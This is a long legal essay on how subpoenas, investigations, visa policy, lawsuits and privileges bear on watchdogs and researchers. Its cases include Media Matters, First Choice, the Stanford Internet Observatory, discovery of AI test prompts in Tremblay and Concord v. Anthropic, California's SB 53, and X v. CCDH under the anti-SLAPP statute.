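Judge Walker, who dissented, thought the FTC was very likely to win. He pointed out that the 2023 article did not mention the FTC or its leaders, and that the agency sent its demand a year and a half later. The record contained no statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker before the investigation. He reasoned that Musk, Miller and the two state attorneys general had no power over the FTC, so their hostility was not evidence of its reasons. Nobody had alleged that the three new staff members were involved in issuing the demand.

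Walker also gave an innocent reading of Ferguson's remarks about progressives. Ferguson believed that officials under President Biden had pressed social media companies to suppress lawful posts. By Walker's count, all seven federal judges and justices who reached the merits of a lawsuit about that pressure had found a First Amendment violation, although the Supreme Court's majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Ferguson feared that the same people would now pursue the same goal from the private sector, through organised boycotts. On this reading, Ferguson talked about progressives because they had just been in government.

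Officials often say what they will investigate and then investigate it. Walker's main example was Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, who had criticised Facebook and Amazon by name before her appointment and then pursued antitrust cases against both. He listed 42 quotations from her. If her remarks didn't make those cases retaliatory, he reasoned, it was hard to see how Ferguson's remarks could make the Media Matters investigation retaliatory, since Ferguson had never mentioned the group.

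Much of this is persuasive. An agreement needs at least two parties, so an investigator who suspected an organised boycott would naturally ask about Media Matters' contacts with other groups. It is less clear why the same investigator would need the group's method for evaluating news sources, or would omit the explanation that the law requires. The FTC might have answered the first point by showing that its other sixteen demands were equally broad, but it never did. The comparison with Khan is also limited, because she had criticised the companies' business practices, and a retaliation claim must begin with protected speech.

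### The settlement

The appeals court heard argument on the injunction on April 13, 2026. A week later the FTC asked to drop its appeal because it had withdrawn the demand, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Media Matters objected because withdrawing the demand would have let the agency avoid a ruling and still try again.

The two sides then settled. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC agreed never to reissue the demand or send the group a substantially similar one. It also stated in writing that Media Matters was not the target of any investigation. The court dismissed the appeal on May 4. Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had followed the proceedings and expected the judges to uphold the injunction. He thought the FTC feared setting a bad precedent for itself.

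The settlement protects Media Matters from a repeat of the FTC's demand but doesn't bind the agency toward anyone else. It also prevented a full appellate decision on the demand. The next recipient can cite the October order, which the judges heavily qualified, and *Paxton*, which is a stronger precedent but concerned a state official. The recipient will also need lawyers; Media Matters had two prominent firms, Covington & Burling and Susman Godfrey, when it filed its complaint.

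### First Choice and the donor list

A group can avoid having to prove an official's motive if the official has demanded the names of its donors. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed that such a demand can injure a group as soon as an official issues it.

First Choice is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force", which publicly accused such groups of misleading people about abortion. His office had received no complaints about First Choice, but in 2023 he subpoenaed it for 28 categories of documents and warned it twice that it could face penalties for contempt if it did not comply. Like an FTC demand, the subpoena was an investigative order issued without a lawsuit.

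Platkin wanted the name, address, phone number and employer of everyone who had donated to First Choice since January 2021, except those who had used one web page. He later said his office hoped to contact a sample of donors and find out whether First Choice had misled them about its work. Its donation page showed parents with babies and young children, and he thought some donors might have believed that First Choice provided abortions.

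First Choice sued in federal court two days before the deadline. The trial judge dismissed the case because no state court had yet ordered the group to hand anything over, and a divided appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed on April 29, 2026. Jennifer Davenport had succeeded Platkin by then, so the case has her name.

Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people give less readily to a group that can't promise to keep their names private. Since *NAACP v. Alabama*, the Court had repeatedly recognised that demands for donors' or members' names have this effect. He wrote that the harm begins when an official makes the demand and lasts "for as long as it remains outstanding". Platkin needed a court order to enforce his subpoena, but this made no difference, because until a court ruled, First Choice could tell donors only that their privacy might be protected.

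Platkin also pointed to the exempt web page, but Gorsuch answered that sparing some donors reduced the injury without removing it. Platkin added that a state court would soon order him to keep the names confidential, but that could not reassure donors who feared the attorney general himself.

The ruling settles only whether First Choice may sue. The Court didn't decide whether the subpoena was unconstitutional, whether it also violated First Choice's right to ask for donations, or whether a credible threat of enforcement would have been enough to let the group sue. It sent the case back to the appeals court. The opinion leaves the *Claire Furnace* rule in place for recipients of federal demands who complain only about what might happen if a court enforces those demands.

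By then the group had spent more than two years establishing its right to be heard. The U.S. Supreme Court awarded it $12,488 in costs, nearly all for printing.

### An AI nonprofit facing a state attorney general

The decision affects organisations well outside the abortion debate. Ropes & Gray's client note *Supreme Court reinforces donor privacy protections permitting immediate federal court challenge* (2026) lists universities, hospitals and advocacy organisations among them. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) says state agencies should expect earlier and more thorough review of broad demands.

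If an attorney general opened a consumer fraud inquiry into an AI nonprofit and demanded a list of everyone who funded it, the nonprofit could sue in federal court under Section 1983, the law that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. It would not have to wait for a state judge to enforce the demand. It would need evidence like First Choice's, which was modest. Some donors said in an anonymous statement that they would have been less likely to give if they had known an official might learn their names, and the director said the demand would make it harder to recruit new donors.

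The nonprofit would then have to win on the merits. The state would need a strong reason for wanting the names and a demand tailored to that reason. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), California failed this test when it demanded the names of two charities' larger donors. An attorney general would have a better chance if he had specific complaints from donors who said the nonprofit had deceived them, especially if he asked only about those donors.

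The nonprofit's legal position would be less certain if the attorney general wanted its emails with legislators or its unpublished test results, because *First Choice* is about donors' identities. For those records, the group could argue retaliation or rely on *Paxton*, though a federal court outside Washington, D.C. could decline to follow that decision. A state that had already sued to enforce its demand could also ask the federal court to stand aside under doctrines that protect pending state cases. New Jersey's attorney general didn't make that argument in the Supreme Court, so the justices didn't need to rule on it.

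*First Choice* doesn't directly govern a subpoena from a private company. Section 1983 applies to people who act with state authority, and the First Amendment restrains the government, so a company that subpoenas a critic out of spite has not committed First Amendment retaliation. Encode would have relied on the associational privilege against OpenAI, which it could raise as a defence without filing a separate lawsuit.

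The decision could still help at the first step of the *Perry* test, which requires showing that disclosure would discourage supporters. Encode could cite it against OpenAI's demand for every source of funds. OpenAI could reply that the justices were writing about officials, who can investigate and prosecute donors. It could also offer to let only its outside lawyers see the names. That might reassure a donor who was afraid of OpenAI, but it could not have protected First Choice's donors, because the attorney general wanted to contact them.

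### Visas and deportation

The government can also pressure a watchdog without demanding records. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a policy of denying visas to foreigners responsible for censoring Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the policy was at first about foreign officials who threatened or fined American platforms. In December a State Department cable told consular officers to review the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Experience in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety" could now count against an applicant. That could easily include work on keeping misinformation out of a chatbot's answers.

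On December 23, 2025, Rubio announced measures against five people. One was Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which publishes research on hate and misinformation on social media. The others were Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. Rubio accused them of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing views the five opposed.

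Ahmed was the most exposed because he lived in the United States as a lawful permanent resident, and Rubio had declared him deportable without warning. He sued the next day. On December 25, federal judge Vernon Broderick in New York temporarily blocked his detention. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that Ahmed accused the government of using immigration law to punish him for his research.

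The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the whole policy in March 2026. Some members had asked it to remove their names from its website, and noncitizens were refusing to sign its reports or travel to its events. Many who still came to meetings no longer signed in. The coalition suspended its events in the United States and planned parallel summits, one in the United States and one abroad, so that nobody would have to cross a border.

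The government replied that the policy concerned conduct, not speech, and that courts owe officials great deference on immigration and foreign affairs. Its lawyer said that someone with no link to a foreign government who simply argued for more content moderation had "nothing to fear from this policy." Chief Judge James Boasberg agreed that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to silence Americans. But when he asked how the five cases fitted that description, the lawyer said he lacked the full factual records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those cases. Breton, who had threatened X with European penalties while in office, was at most a closer case. The government had not linked any of the researchers or nonprofit leaders to the use of a foreign state's power.

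On July 14, 2026, Boasberg suspended the policy until the lawsuit ends because it probably discriminated against one side of a public debate. His order covers everyone the policy affects, not just the coalition's members. Fragomen, an immigration law firm, advised that applicants should not lose visas over this kind of work while the order stands, and expected the State Department to appeal. Boasberg refused to separately bar retaliation against people who had helped with the lawsuit because he found no concrete threat, but he allowed the coalition to ask again.

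He also did not decide whether the government may deport Ahmed or keep the other four out. Ahmed's protection from detention came from Broderick's order, which was still in effect at the start of January 2026, according to Inner City Press (2026).

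## Discovery against the Stanford Internet Observatory, and what researchers may keep confidential

Rubio accused Imran Ahmed of helping to suppress Americans' speech online. A group of American academics had been fighting much the same accusation in court since 2023.

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied how people abuse online platforms, for instance to exploit children or spread false rumours. In July 2020 it joined other research groups in the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), which spent about three months tracking false claims about voting. The analysts, mostly undergraduates, opened a "ticket" for each rumour in Jira, a task-tracking program, and sometimes sent the ticket to the platform where the rumour was spreading. The platforms did nothing about two-thirds of the time, according to Renée DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*. DiResta was the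 observatory's research manager and also helped lead the Virality Project, a smaller effort that followed rumours about COVID-19 vaccines.

### Hines v. Stamos

On May 2, 2023, America First Legal, an organisation run by Stephen Miller, filed a class action over both projects. It represented Jim Hoft, the founder of the website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, who co-directed the group Health Freedom Louisiana. The defendants included DiResta, the observatory's founding director Alex Stamos, Stanford itself, Kate Starbird of the University of Washington and the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In the complaint, the plaintiffs called the research "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history" and claimed that the researchers had conspired with the government to get social media companies to remove lawful posts.

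The First Amendment restrains the government, and none of the defendants were part of it. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) that a judge should have thrown the complaint out the next day. But a private person who conspires with officials to violate someone's rights can be liable along with them, so the plaintiffs had a legal theory. They lacked evidence for it and hoped to find some in discovery.

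The defendants asked for arbitration or dismissal in August 2023, according to a 2024 appeals court opinion in the case, available on FindLaw. In December 2024 the trial judge, Terry Doughty, refused to dismiss the case for lack of personal jurisdiction, which is a court's power over people from elsewhere. He allowed discovery into the defendants' dealings with Louisiana. America First Legal declared "VICTORY" in a press release and predicted that the documents would show "active steps to censor citizens in Louisiana". Getting a Louisianan's posts removed would have counted as a dealing with Louisiana, so discovery extended to the tickets.

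Hines's posts turned up in one ticket. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the EIP a list of more than 200 web pages and posts, including one in which Hines urged her followers to lobby for an end to the public health emergency. An analyst marked it as out of scope because it had nothing to do with the election. The next day Facebook removed a different post of hers, which linked to an article called *Masks Don't Work*, and showed her page to fewer people. Hines argued that the timing connected the two events. Stanford handed over its documents mentioning her, none of which recorded any contact with Facebook about her.

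Hoft was closer to having a case. The Gateway Pundit appeared in nineteen tickets, and the researchers had sent some of those to platforms. But in one instance Facebook had labelled the post hours before the ticket arrived. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, months after the EIP finished monitoring, and nothing in discovery linked the researchers to the decision.

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court could remedy. Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026, because neither plaintiff could trace an injury to the researchers. Only Hines appealed, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, ruled against her on November 24. Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion.

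The judges thought timing alone was too weak a link, especially since Facebook had its own rules against false health claims and Hines didn't dispute that her posts broke them. They took this reasoning from *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar lawsuit against federal officials, also for lack of standing. Hines had been a plaintiff in that case too. Her lawyers suggested that unseen Slack or Zoom messages might contain the proof. The judges replied that she had never challenged Stanford's document production or asked the court to order more.

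The decision is narrow. The Fifth Circuit did not publish the opinion as binding precedent, and it did not consider whether telling a platform about a post is protected speech. Researchers whose report had led Facebook to delete something would need a different defence. A research group's records can also help it. Without the ticket containing the analyst's note about scope, Stanford would have had a harder time explaining what happened to the Democrats' list.

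### The House committee

The House Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed the observatory on April 12, 2023, three weeks before the lawsuit. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, wanted to know whether the executive branch had pressed companies "and other intermediaries" to censor lawful speech, according to the committee's *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation*. That is a proper question for Congress. If officials had been using academics to get posts removed, the proof would probably be in the academics' files. In a June 1 letter, the House Judiciary Committee (2023) complained that Stanford had not produced enough and pointed to the Jira tickets.

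A congressional subpoena leaves its recipient with fewer options than a subpoena in a lawsuit. Rule 45 doesn't apply, so a written objection doesn't suspend the duty to comply. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that judges may not block a subpoena that a committee issues as part of its legislative work. A recipient who thinks the subpoena is improper can usually only refuse to comply and risk a contempt charge.

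The committee can also publish what it receives. Jordan released the tickets, and DiResta now cites them as evidence that the government made no demands. The exposure was more serious for the students who had worked on the project. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the committee had asked for records about undergraduates and graduate students and published their names. The free-speech group FIRE, which defends people across the political spectrum, wrote in its *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* that subpoenaing academics about their research raised "serious red flags".

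### What happened to the observatory

Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract lapse, and other members of the eight-person team were told to look for work elsewhere. Platformer concluded that the university was winding the observatory down and that the lab would do no more election research. Jordan welcomed the news, posting "Free speech wins again!"

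Stanford disputes this. The Stanford Internet Observatory said in a statement on its website that its work on child safety, its journal and its annual conference would continue under a faculty director, Jeff Hancock, and that its staff would still study misinformation around the 2024 election. It said that Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons and that the university had not dismantled the observatory "as a result of outside pressure". It acknowledged that its founding grants would soon run out, and criticised lawsuits and congressional investigations that chill research.

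DiResta and America First Legal disagree on most things, but both say that the observatory shut down. DiResta blames the combination of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure, and says she lost her job as a result.

Doughty allowed discovery in *Hines* six months after the cuts, so it cannot have caused them, but earlier costs could have. Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal defence by June 2024, according to Platformer, which counted three lawsuits against the observatory and its researchers. The staff were also answering the House committee during the same period. Nobody has published figures that separate the cost of *Hines* from the rest.

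Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) cites a Washington Post report that the observatory was struggling to raise money because the climate had become so hostile. The litigation probably made the shortfall worse. It is much less clear that the observatory would have kept its election work without the lawsuits, since expiring grants alone can close a five-year-old lab.

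### The researcher's privilege

The Stanford researchers had little prospect of keeping the tickets private, because they were defendants and the tickets recorded the conduct at issue. Researchers who are not parties to a lawsuit can withhold more. Some courts give them a researcher's privilege, a limited protection for scholars' confidential sources and unpublished material, modelled on the one for reporters. The leading example is *In re Cusumano* (1998), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England.

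Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard interviewed more than 40 current and former Netscape employees for their book on the contest between Microsoft and Netscape over web browsers. Meanwhile, the US government was suing Microsoft for using its dominance in operating systems to push Netscape's browser aside. Microsoft's main defence was that Netscape had damaged itself through bad management. Microsoft obtained the book's manuscript, found quotations that supported this defence, and subpoenaed the professors' notes, tapes and transcripts.

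The court decided that professors deserve the protection that reporters get, because scholars also gather information for the public, and their sources would stop talking if anyone could subpoena the interviews. To qualify, a person must have intended from the start to publish the findings. The protection covers confidential material, and the judges did not rule on any other kind. Microsoft argued that the interviews were not confidential, since the professors had let Netscape executives and outside reviewers read the manuscript before the people quoted in it did. The judges thought the professors' promise to show interviewees their quotations before publication made the interviews confidential enough.

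The court then applies a balancing test. The party that wants the material must show that its claim of need and relevance is not frivolous. The researcher must then give a reason for withholding it, and the judge weighs the need against the harm to the flow of information.

Microsoft had a real need for the tapes, which probably contained more of what it was looking for. But the book named the people it quoted, so Microsoft, which had eight lawyers working on its appeal brief alone, could have questioned them directly. The court accepted that executives would be less open with these professors and other scholars if a competitor could obtain the tapes. It also gave special weight to the professors' lack of any stake in the antitrust case. Microsoft lost, although the trial judge kept the power to inspect particular tapes privately if a quotation in the book conflicted with other evidence.

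A watchdog like Tyler Johnston could cite much of this. He gathered the material for *The OpenAI Files* in order to publish it, and some of his sources spoke in confidence. Unlike Netscape's managers, those sources were anonymous, so OpenAI could have strengthened its claim of need by arguing that nobody else could tell it what they had said. Johnston would have answered that exposure could also do far more harm to anonymous sources.

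The privilege is weaker in criminal investigations. Researchers at Boston College had recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep the tapes secret until the speakers died. British police wanted the tapes for an inquiry into a 1972 killing, and in 2012 the First Circuit rejected the researchers' attempt to stop the subpoenas. A year later it cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11, because the others were not relevant enough to the killing.

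### NSO Group and Citizen Lab

The relevance requirement also gave most of the protection to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital surveillance. In 2019 it helped WhatsApp identify people whose phones had been attacked with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. WhatsApp and its owner, now called Meta, sued NSO in California over attacks on about 1,400 devices. NSO then sought Citizen Lab's files on the investigation. Because the lab is in Canada, NSO had to ask the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, for a letter rogatory, a request from one country's court for help from another's.

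NSO had a reasonable argument for seeking Citizen Lab's files. WhatsApp planned to use testimony from the lab, which had classed some of the targets as members of "civil society", such as journalists and human rights defenders. NSO says that governments use its product against criminals and terrorists, and it wanted to see how the lab had classified the targets. Citizen Lab answered that handing over its raw files would expose people already harmed by the spyware to more harassment, including from their own governments.

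In March 2024 Hamilton refused most of the request without relying on any privilege. In her order in the Northern District of California case *WhatsApp Inc. et al v. NSO Group Technologies Limited et al* (2024), she explained that NSO could get the technical evidence from WhatsApp itself. She doubted that the victims' identities mattered to the case, so she told WhatsApp to say whether it would rely on allegations about them at trial. If not, she would exclude those allegations and refuse NSO the discovery.

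NSO tried again in April, and in May Hamilton rejected its demand as "plainly overbroad". She left room for a narrower request if NSO could point to evidence that particular people on the list were involved in crime or terrorism, according to The Intercept's *They Exposed an Israeli Spyware Firm* (2024). The Record reports that she also refused to let NSO question one of the lab's researchers under oath.

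NSO had meanwhile received thousands of documents about the lab's investigation from WhatsApp and Meta, which had to produce their own files as parties to the case. A watchdog that shares its findings with a company can therefore lose control of them when that company goes to court, even if no judge orders the watchdog to produce anything.

### Shield laws and the PRESS Act

About forty US states have shield laws, which let journalists refuse to identify sources and often to hand over unpublished material. These can be stronger than the researcher's privilege, since a judge may not be allowed to weigh the other side's need for the information. But each state's legislature has decided who counts as a journalist.

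California's shield law covers people connected with newspapers, magazines and other periodicals, and with broadcasters. Apple tried to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two news websites. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court held that the law protected the sites' operators even though they published only online. In *Too Much Media v. Hale* (2011), New Jersey's highest court refused to let Shellee Hale protect her sources. Hale said she was investigating a security breach at a software company, and the company sued her for defamation over accusations she posted on an internet message board. The court held that a message board didn't resemble the news media listed in New Jersey's statute.

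Hale's position was close to that of an independent tester who finds a flaw in a chatbot and describes it on a forum. A lack of pay can also be an obstacle. Texas generally requires that journalism provide a substantial part of a person's livelihood or substantial financial gain, which would exclude most volunteers. Its statute also covers scholars and researchers employed by universities. Delaware's definition of a reporter is broader and includes scholars, educators and polemicists if they earn their living by preparing information for the public or regularly spend many hours on it.

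It is hard to tell whether most of these laws cover nonprofit staff, because the same person may write reports on AI companies, as a journalist would, and also lobby legislators. A judge might also ask whether the group publishes regularly enough to count as a periodical.

State shield laws often don't apply in federal court. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges apply state privileges only where state law governs the claim. In a copyright or Computer Fraud and Abuse Act case they apply federal law, and Congress has not given reporters a statutory privilege. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to let reporters withhold their sources from a grand jury, but lower courts have since recognized limited privileges in civil cases.

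The PRESS Act was meant to fill this gap by stopping federal courts and agencies from forcing journalists to reveal sources or unpublished records, except to prevent terrorism or imminent violence. The bill defined a journalist as anyone who regularly gathers and publishes information on matters of public interest, so a watchdog that regularly published reports might have qualified. The House passed it by voice vote in January 2024. That November Donald Trump told Republicans to kill the bill, and in December Senator Tom Cotton blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. It expired with that Congress in January 2025.

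### Test prompts as research records

Unlike Cusumano and Yoffie, AI testers also have records of the prompts they typed and the answers they got. Companies want these records when someone accuses a model of misbehaving, because they show how often it failed, and a failure in one of two attempts is far more serious than one in ten thousand. OpenAI raised the number of attempts as an objection to the New York Times's testing of ChatGPT.

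The main protection for prompts is the work-product doctrine, which covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare in anticipation of a lawsuit. The other side can get fact work product if it has a substantial need for it, but opinion work product, which contains a lawyer's own thinking, is almost impossible to obtain.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Their lawyers had tested ChatGPT beforehand and used some of the results in the complaint. OpenAI asked for the rest, including the account settings and the tests that had found nothing. A magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to hand over everything. He reasoned that they had given up work-product protection by relying on the favourable results, and that OpenAI couldn't reproduce the tests without the exact prompts and settings (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). In August 2024 the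 district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, overruled him. She held that the prompts were opinion work product because lawyers had written them and they revealed how the lawyers thought the model should be questioned.

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (Northern District of California, 2025), music publishers accuse Anthropic's model Claude of reproducing song lyrics. The publishers had their own investigators as well as lawyers. By May 2025 they had produced 4,659 records of prompts and answers, and Anthropic wanted everything they had left out. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen followed *Tremblay* and refused for the time being. She thought Anthropic's requests went too far when nobody yet knew what the publishers would argue at trial.

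That had changed by December. The publishers planned to call investigators to testify that anyone could still get lyrics out of Claude after Anthropic had added safeguards. Van Keulen ordered the publishers to produce every prompt that their investigators and client witnesses had submitted since the lawsuit began, including those that failed. The order covered even prompts that lawyers had written and passed to an investigator, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025). She protected the prompts that lawyers had submitted themselves.

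The judge also protected the records of the pre-lawsuit investigation, because the publishers would use the investigation mainly to show how easy the lyrics were to obtain, and she thought Anthropic needed only the numbers for that purpose. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) quotes her reasoning that publishers who were "supplying the numerator" could not keep the denominator from Anthropic.

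A person who experiments without a lawyer has less protection from discovery. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect documents that a client had made with an AI tool on his own initiative and later sent to his lawyers. The documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy, and under the tool's terms, what he typed was not confidential. A business version with stricter terms might have led to a different result, according to Inside Class Actions (2026).

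The work-product doctrine wouldn't cover most watchdogs' testing, because an evaluator who probes a chatbot in order to write a public report isn't preparing for a lawsuit. Hiring a lawyer to supervise the testing would help only if the group really expected litigation, and *Concord* suggests that the protection would shrink once the tester testified. The remaining protection is the researcher's privilege, which suits interviews better than prompts because a tester who uses the company's own service has already sent the company every prompt.

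The company may also still have an outside tester's prompts. Van Keulen ordered Anthropic to give the publishers five million randomly chosen exchanges between Claude and its users from September 2023 to March 2024, and let it mark them as confidential to protect its users' privacy. Those exchanges could include prompts from outside testers.

Testers can make a dispute over their records less likely by publishing how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Anthropic's argument was strongest on those figures, and a careful study should report them anyway.

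### Insiders who talk to watchdogs

Some of the most useful information about AI companies comes from their employees. Since January 2026, SB 53, the California law that Encode had supported, has barred companies that train the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company.

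SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 also leaves out contractors and unpaid advisers, whom the vetoed SB 1047 would have included. Outside experts often test models before release, so this excludes some of the people best placed to notice a danger.

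SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but it doesn't mention journalists or nonprofits. Companies have a good reason to want this limit, because details of an unreleased model could help competitors or attackers, and officials can keep them secret better than a small charity can.

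These rules regulate what an employer may do to its staff, so they give an outside watchdog no ground for refusing a subpoena for the names of its sources. The watchdog would have to rely on the associational privilege, or persuade a judge to treat its work as journalism or scholarship. The rules protect an employee from retaliation for sending evidence of a danger to the attorney general, but if she emails the same evidence to a watchdog, her employer may be able to subpoena the email and dismiss her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

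## X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate: a suit ended by an anti-SLAPP law

Outside critics often have a contract with the company they write about too, because they accepted its terms of service when they opened an account. In July 2023 X tried to use those terms against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), run by Imran Ahmed, in a suit for tens of millions of dollars. The government later tried to deport Ahmed. In that separate dispute, a federal judge dismissed his lawsuit in September 2026, according to *We will not be silenced*, by CCDH's Sarah K (2026).

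### What the group published and how it got the data

CCDH consists of two affiliated nonprofits, one in Washington and one in London. X complained about three of its publications, which Judge Charles Breyer described in his ruling (FindLaw, *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike*). *The Disinformation Dozen* (March 2021) attributed almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people. A November 2022 article disputed Musk's claim that hate speech on the platform had fallen. *Toxic Twitter* (February 2023) estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising.

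For *Toxic Twitter*, the researchers collected 9,615 public tweets from the ten accounts using SNScrape, a program that runs the platform's own search function and copies the results. The terms of service that CCDH accepted in 2019 banned this kind of automated copying, known as scraping, without the company's consent.

The two earlier publications used Brandwatch, a commercial tool that analyses posts under a licence from X. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, and X alleged that the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit and Brandwatch subscriber, had lent CCDH its login in breach of the foundation's contract with Brandwatch. X also alleged that at least eight regular advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's work and at least five others had put off planned campaigns.

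### Why X didn't sue for defamation

X Corp.'s original complaint, *X Corp v. CCDH* (2023), made four claims. X alleged that CCDH broke its terms of service by scraping. The other three claims concerned the Brandwatch data and alleged that CCDH violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch, and induced Brandwatch to break that contract.

X said that CCDH's reports were misleading and cherry-picked, but it did not sue for defamation. A defamation claim would have required X to prove both falsehood and fault, neither of which a company has to prove when suing for breach of contract. When Breyer asked X's lawyer, Jon Hawk, why there was no defamation claim, Hawk answered that X saw the dispute as "a contract and intentional tort case."

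CCDH said X didn't sue for defamation because it couldn't allege that the group had knowingly published anything false, and because it didn't want discovery into what was on its platform. Nobody proved the second reason, but a defamation suit would have allowed CCDH to demand X's internal data on hate speech.

X also sued up to fifty unnamed people or organisations. It described them as CCDH's supporters and funders and planned to identify them later. X relied partly on a senator's remark that CCDH was a "foreign dark money group". Breyer dismissed these claims because the allegations were too vague. If the claims had survived, X could have used discovery to look for CCDH's donors, much as OpenAI asked Encode for every source of its funds.

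### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

California's anti-SLAPP statute lets a defendant file a "special motion to strike" early in a lawsuit. The judge decides it in two steps.

The defendant must first show that the claim arises from something it did to exercise its right of free speech or petition in connection with a public issue. It doesn't have to prove at this stage that it acted lawfully. If the defendant meets this burden, the plaintiff must show a reasonable probability of winning the claim, or the court strikes it.

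In a California state court, filing an anti-SLAPP motion normally pauses discovery until the judge rules, although the judge can allow specific requests for good cause. A defendant who wins the motion is entitled to recover its legal fees, while a plaintiff who defeats it gets fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant to cause delay. These rules make a weak suit riskier for the company that brings it and cheaper for the critic to defend.

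Federal judges apply a reduced version of the anti-SLAPP law because they have to follow the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The law doesn't cover claims under federal law, so CCDH couldn't use it against the CFAA claim. If the defendant argues that the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true, the judge uses the same test as for an ordinary motion to dismiss. If the defendant instead disputes the plaintiff's evidence, the judge has to treat the motion like one for summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence before trial, and the plaintiff can usually get discovery first. Federal judges also tend to give plaintiffs a chance to fix a defective complaint.

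In November 2023 CCDH filed a combined anti-SLAPP motion and ordinary motion to dismiss (*Defendants CCDH US and CCDH UK's Motion to Dismiss and Anti-SLAPP Motion*, 2023). It challenged only whether the complaint was legally sufficient, so Breyer could rule before any discovery into whether the allegations were true.

### The first step: gathering data to publish it

On March 25, 2024, less than eight months after X sued, Breyer ruled for CCDH on every claim. He first decided whether the three state-law claims arose from protected speech.

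X argued that its claims did not arise from protected activity, because they concerned how CCDH had obtained the data and would have been the same if the group had never published. Breyer disagreed for two reasons. First, California law protects gathering information in order to report it, which covered both the scraping and the Brandwatch searches. Second, X could argue at the second step of the analysis that CCDH had gathered the data unlawfully. Cyberlaw Clinic's *District Court Rules In Favor of Free Speech and Against X Corp* (2024) notes that he drew throughout on a brief the Harvard clinic had written for the Public Participation Project, which campaigns for anti-SLAPP laws.

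X didn't dispute that hate speech and vaccines are public issues, so CCDH had passed the first step of the anti-SLAPP test. Breyer also considered damages, which all three claims require. X had claimed only the money it lost when advertisers reacted to the reports, and Hawk conceded at the hearing that X had alleged no harm that would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the tweets and thrown them away.

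### Lost advertising as contract damages

X now had to show that it would probably win. Breyer didn't decide whether CCDH had broken the ban on scraping. He ruled, under both contract law and the First Amendment, that X could not recover the advertising revenue even if CCDH had broken it. In *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, law professor Eric Goldman counts this among the most complex parts of the ruling.

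Contract law gives an injured party what it would have had if the other side had kept its promise. The injured party can recover losses that follow directly from the breach, but it can recover more remote losses only if the party that broke the contract knew or should have known, when making it, that they might result. In the classic example, the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*, a carrier took a week too long to deliver a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill's owner sued for the profits he lost while the mill stood idle. His claim failed because he had never told the carrier that the mill couldn't run without the shaft.

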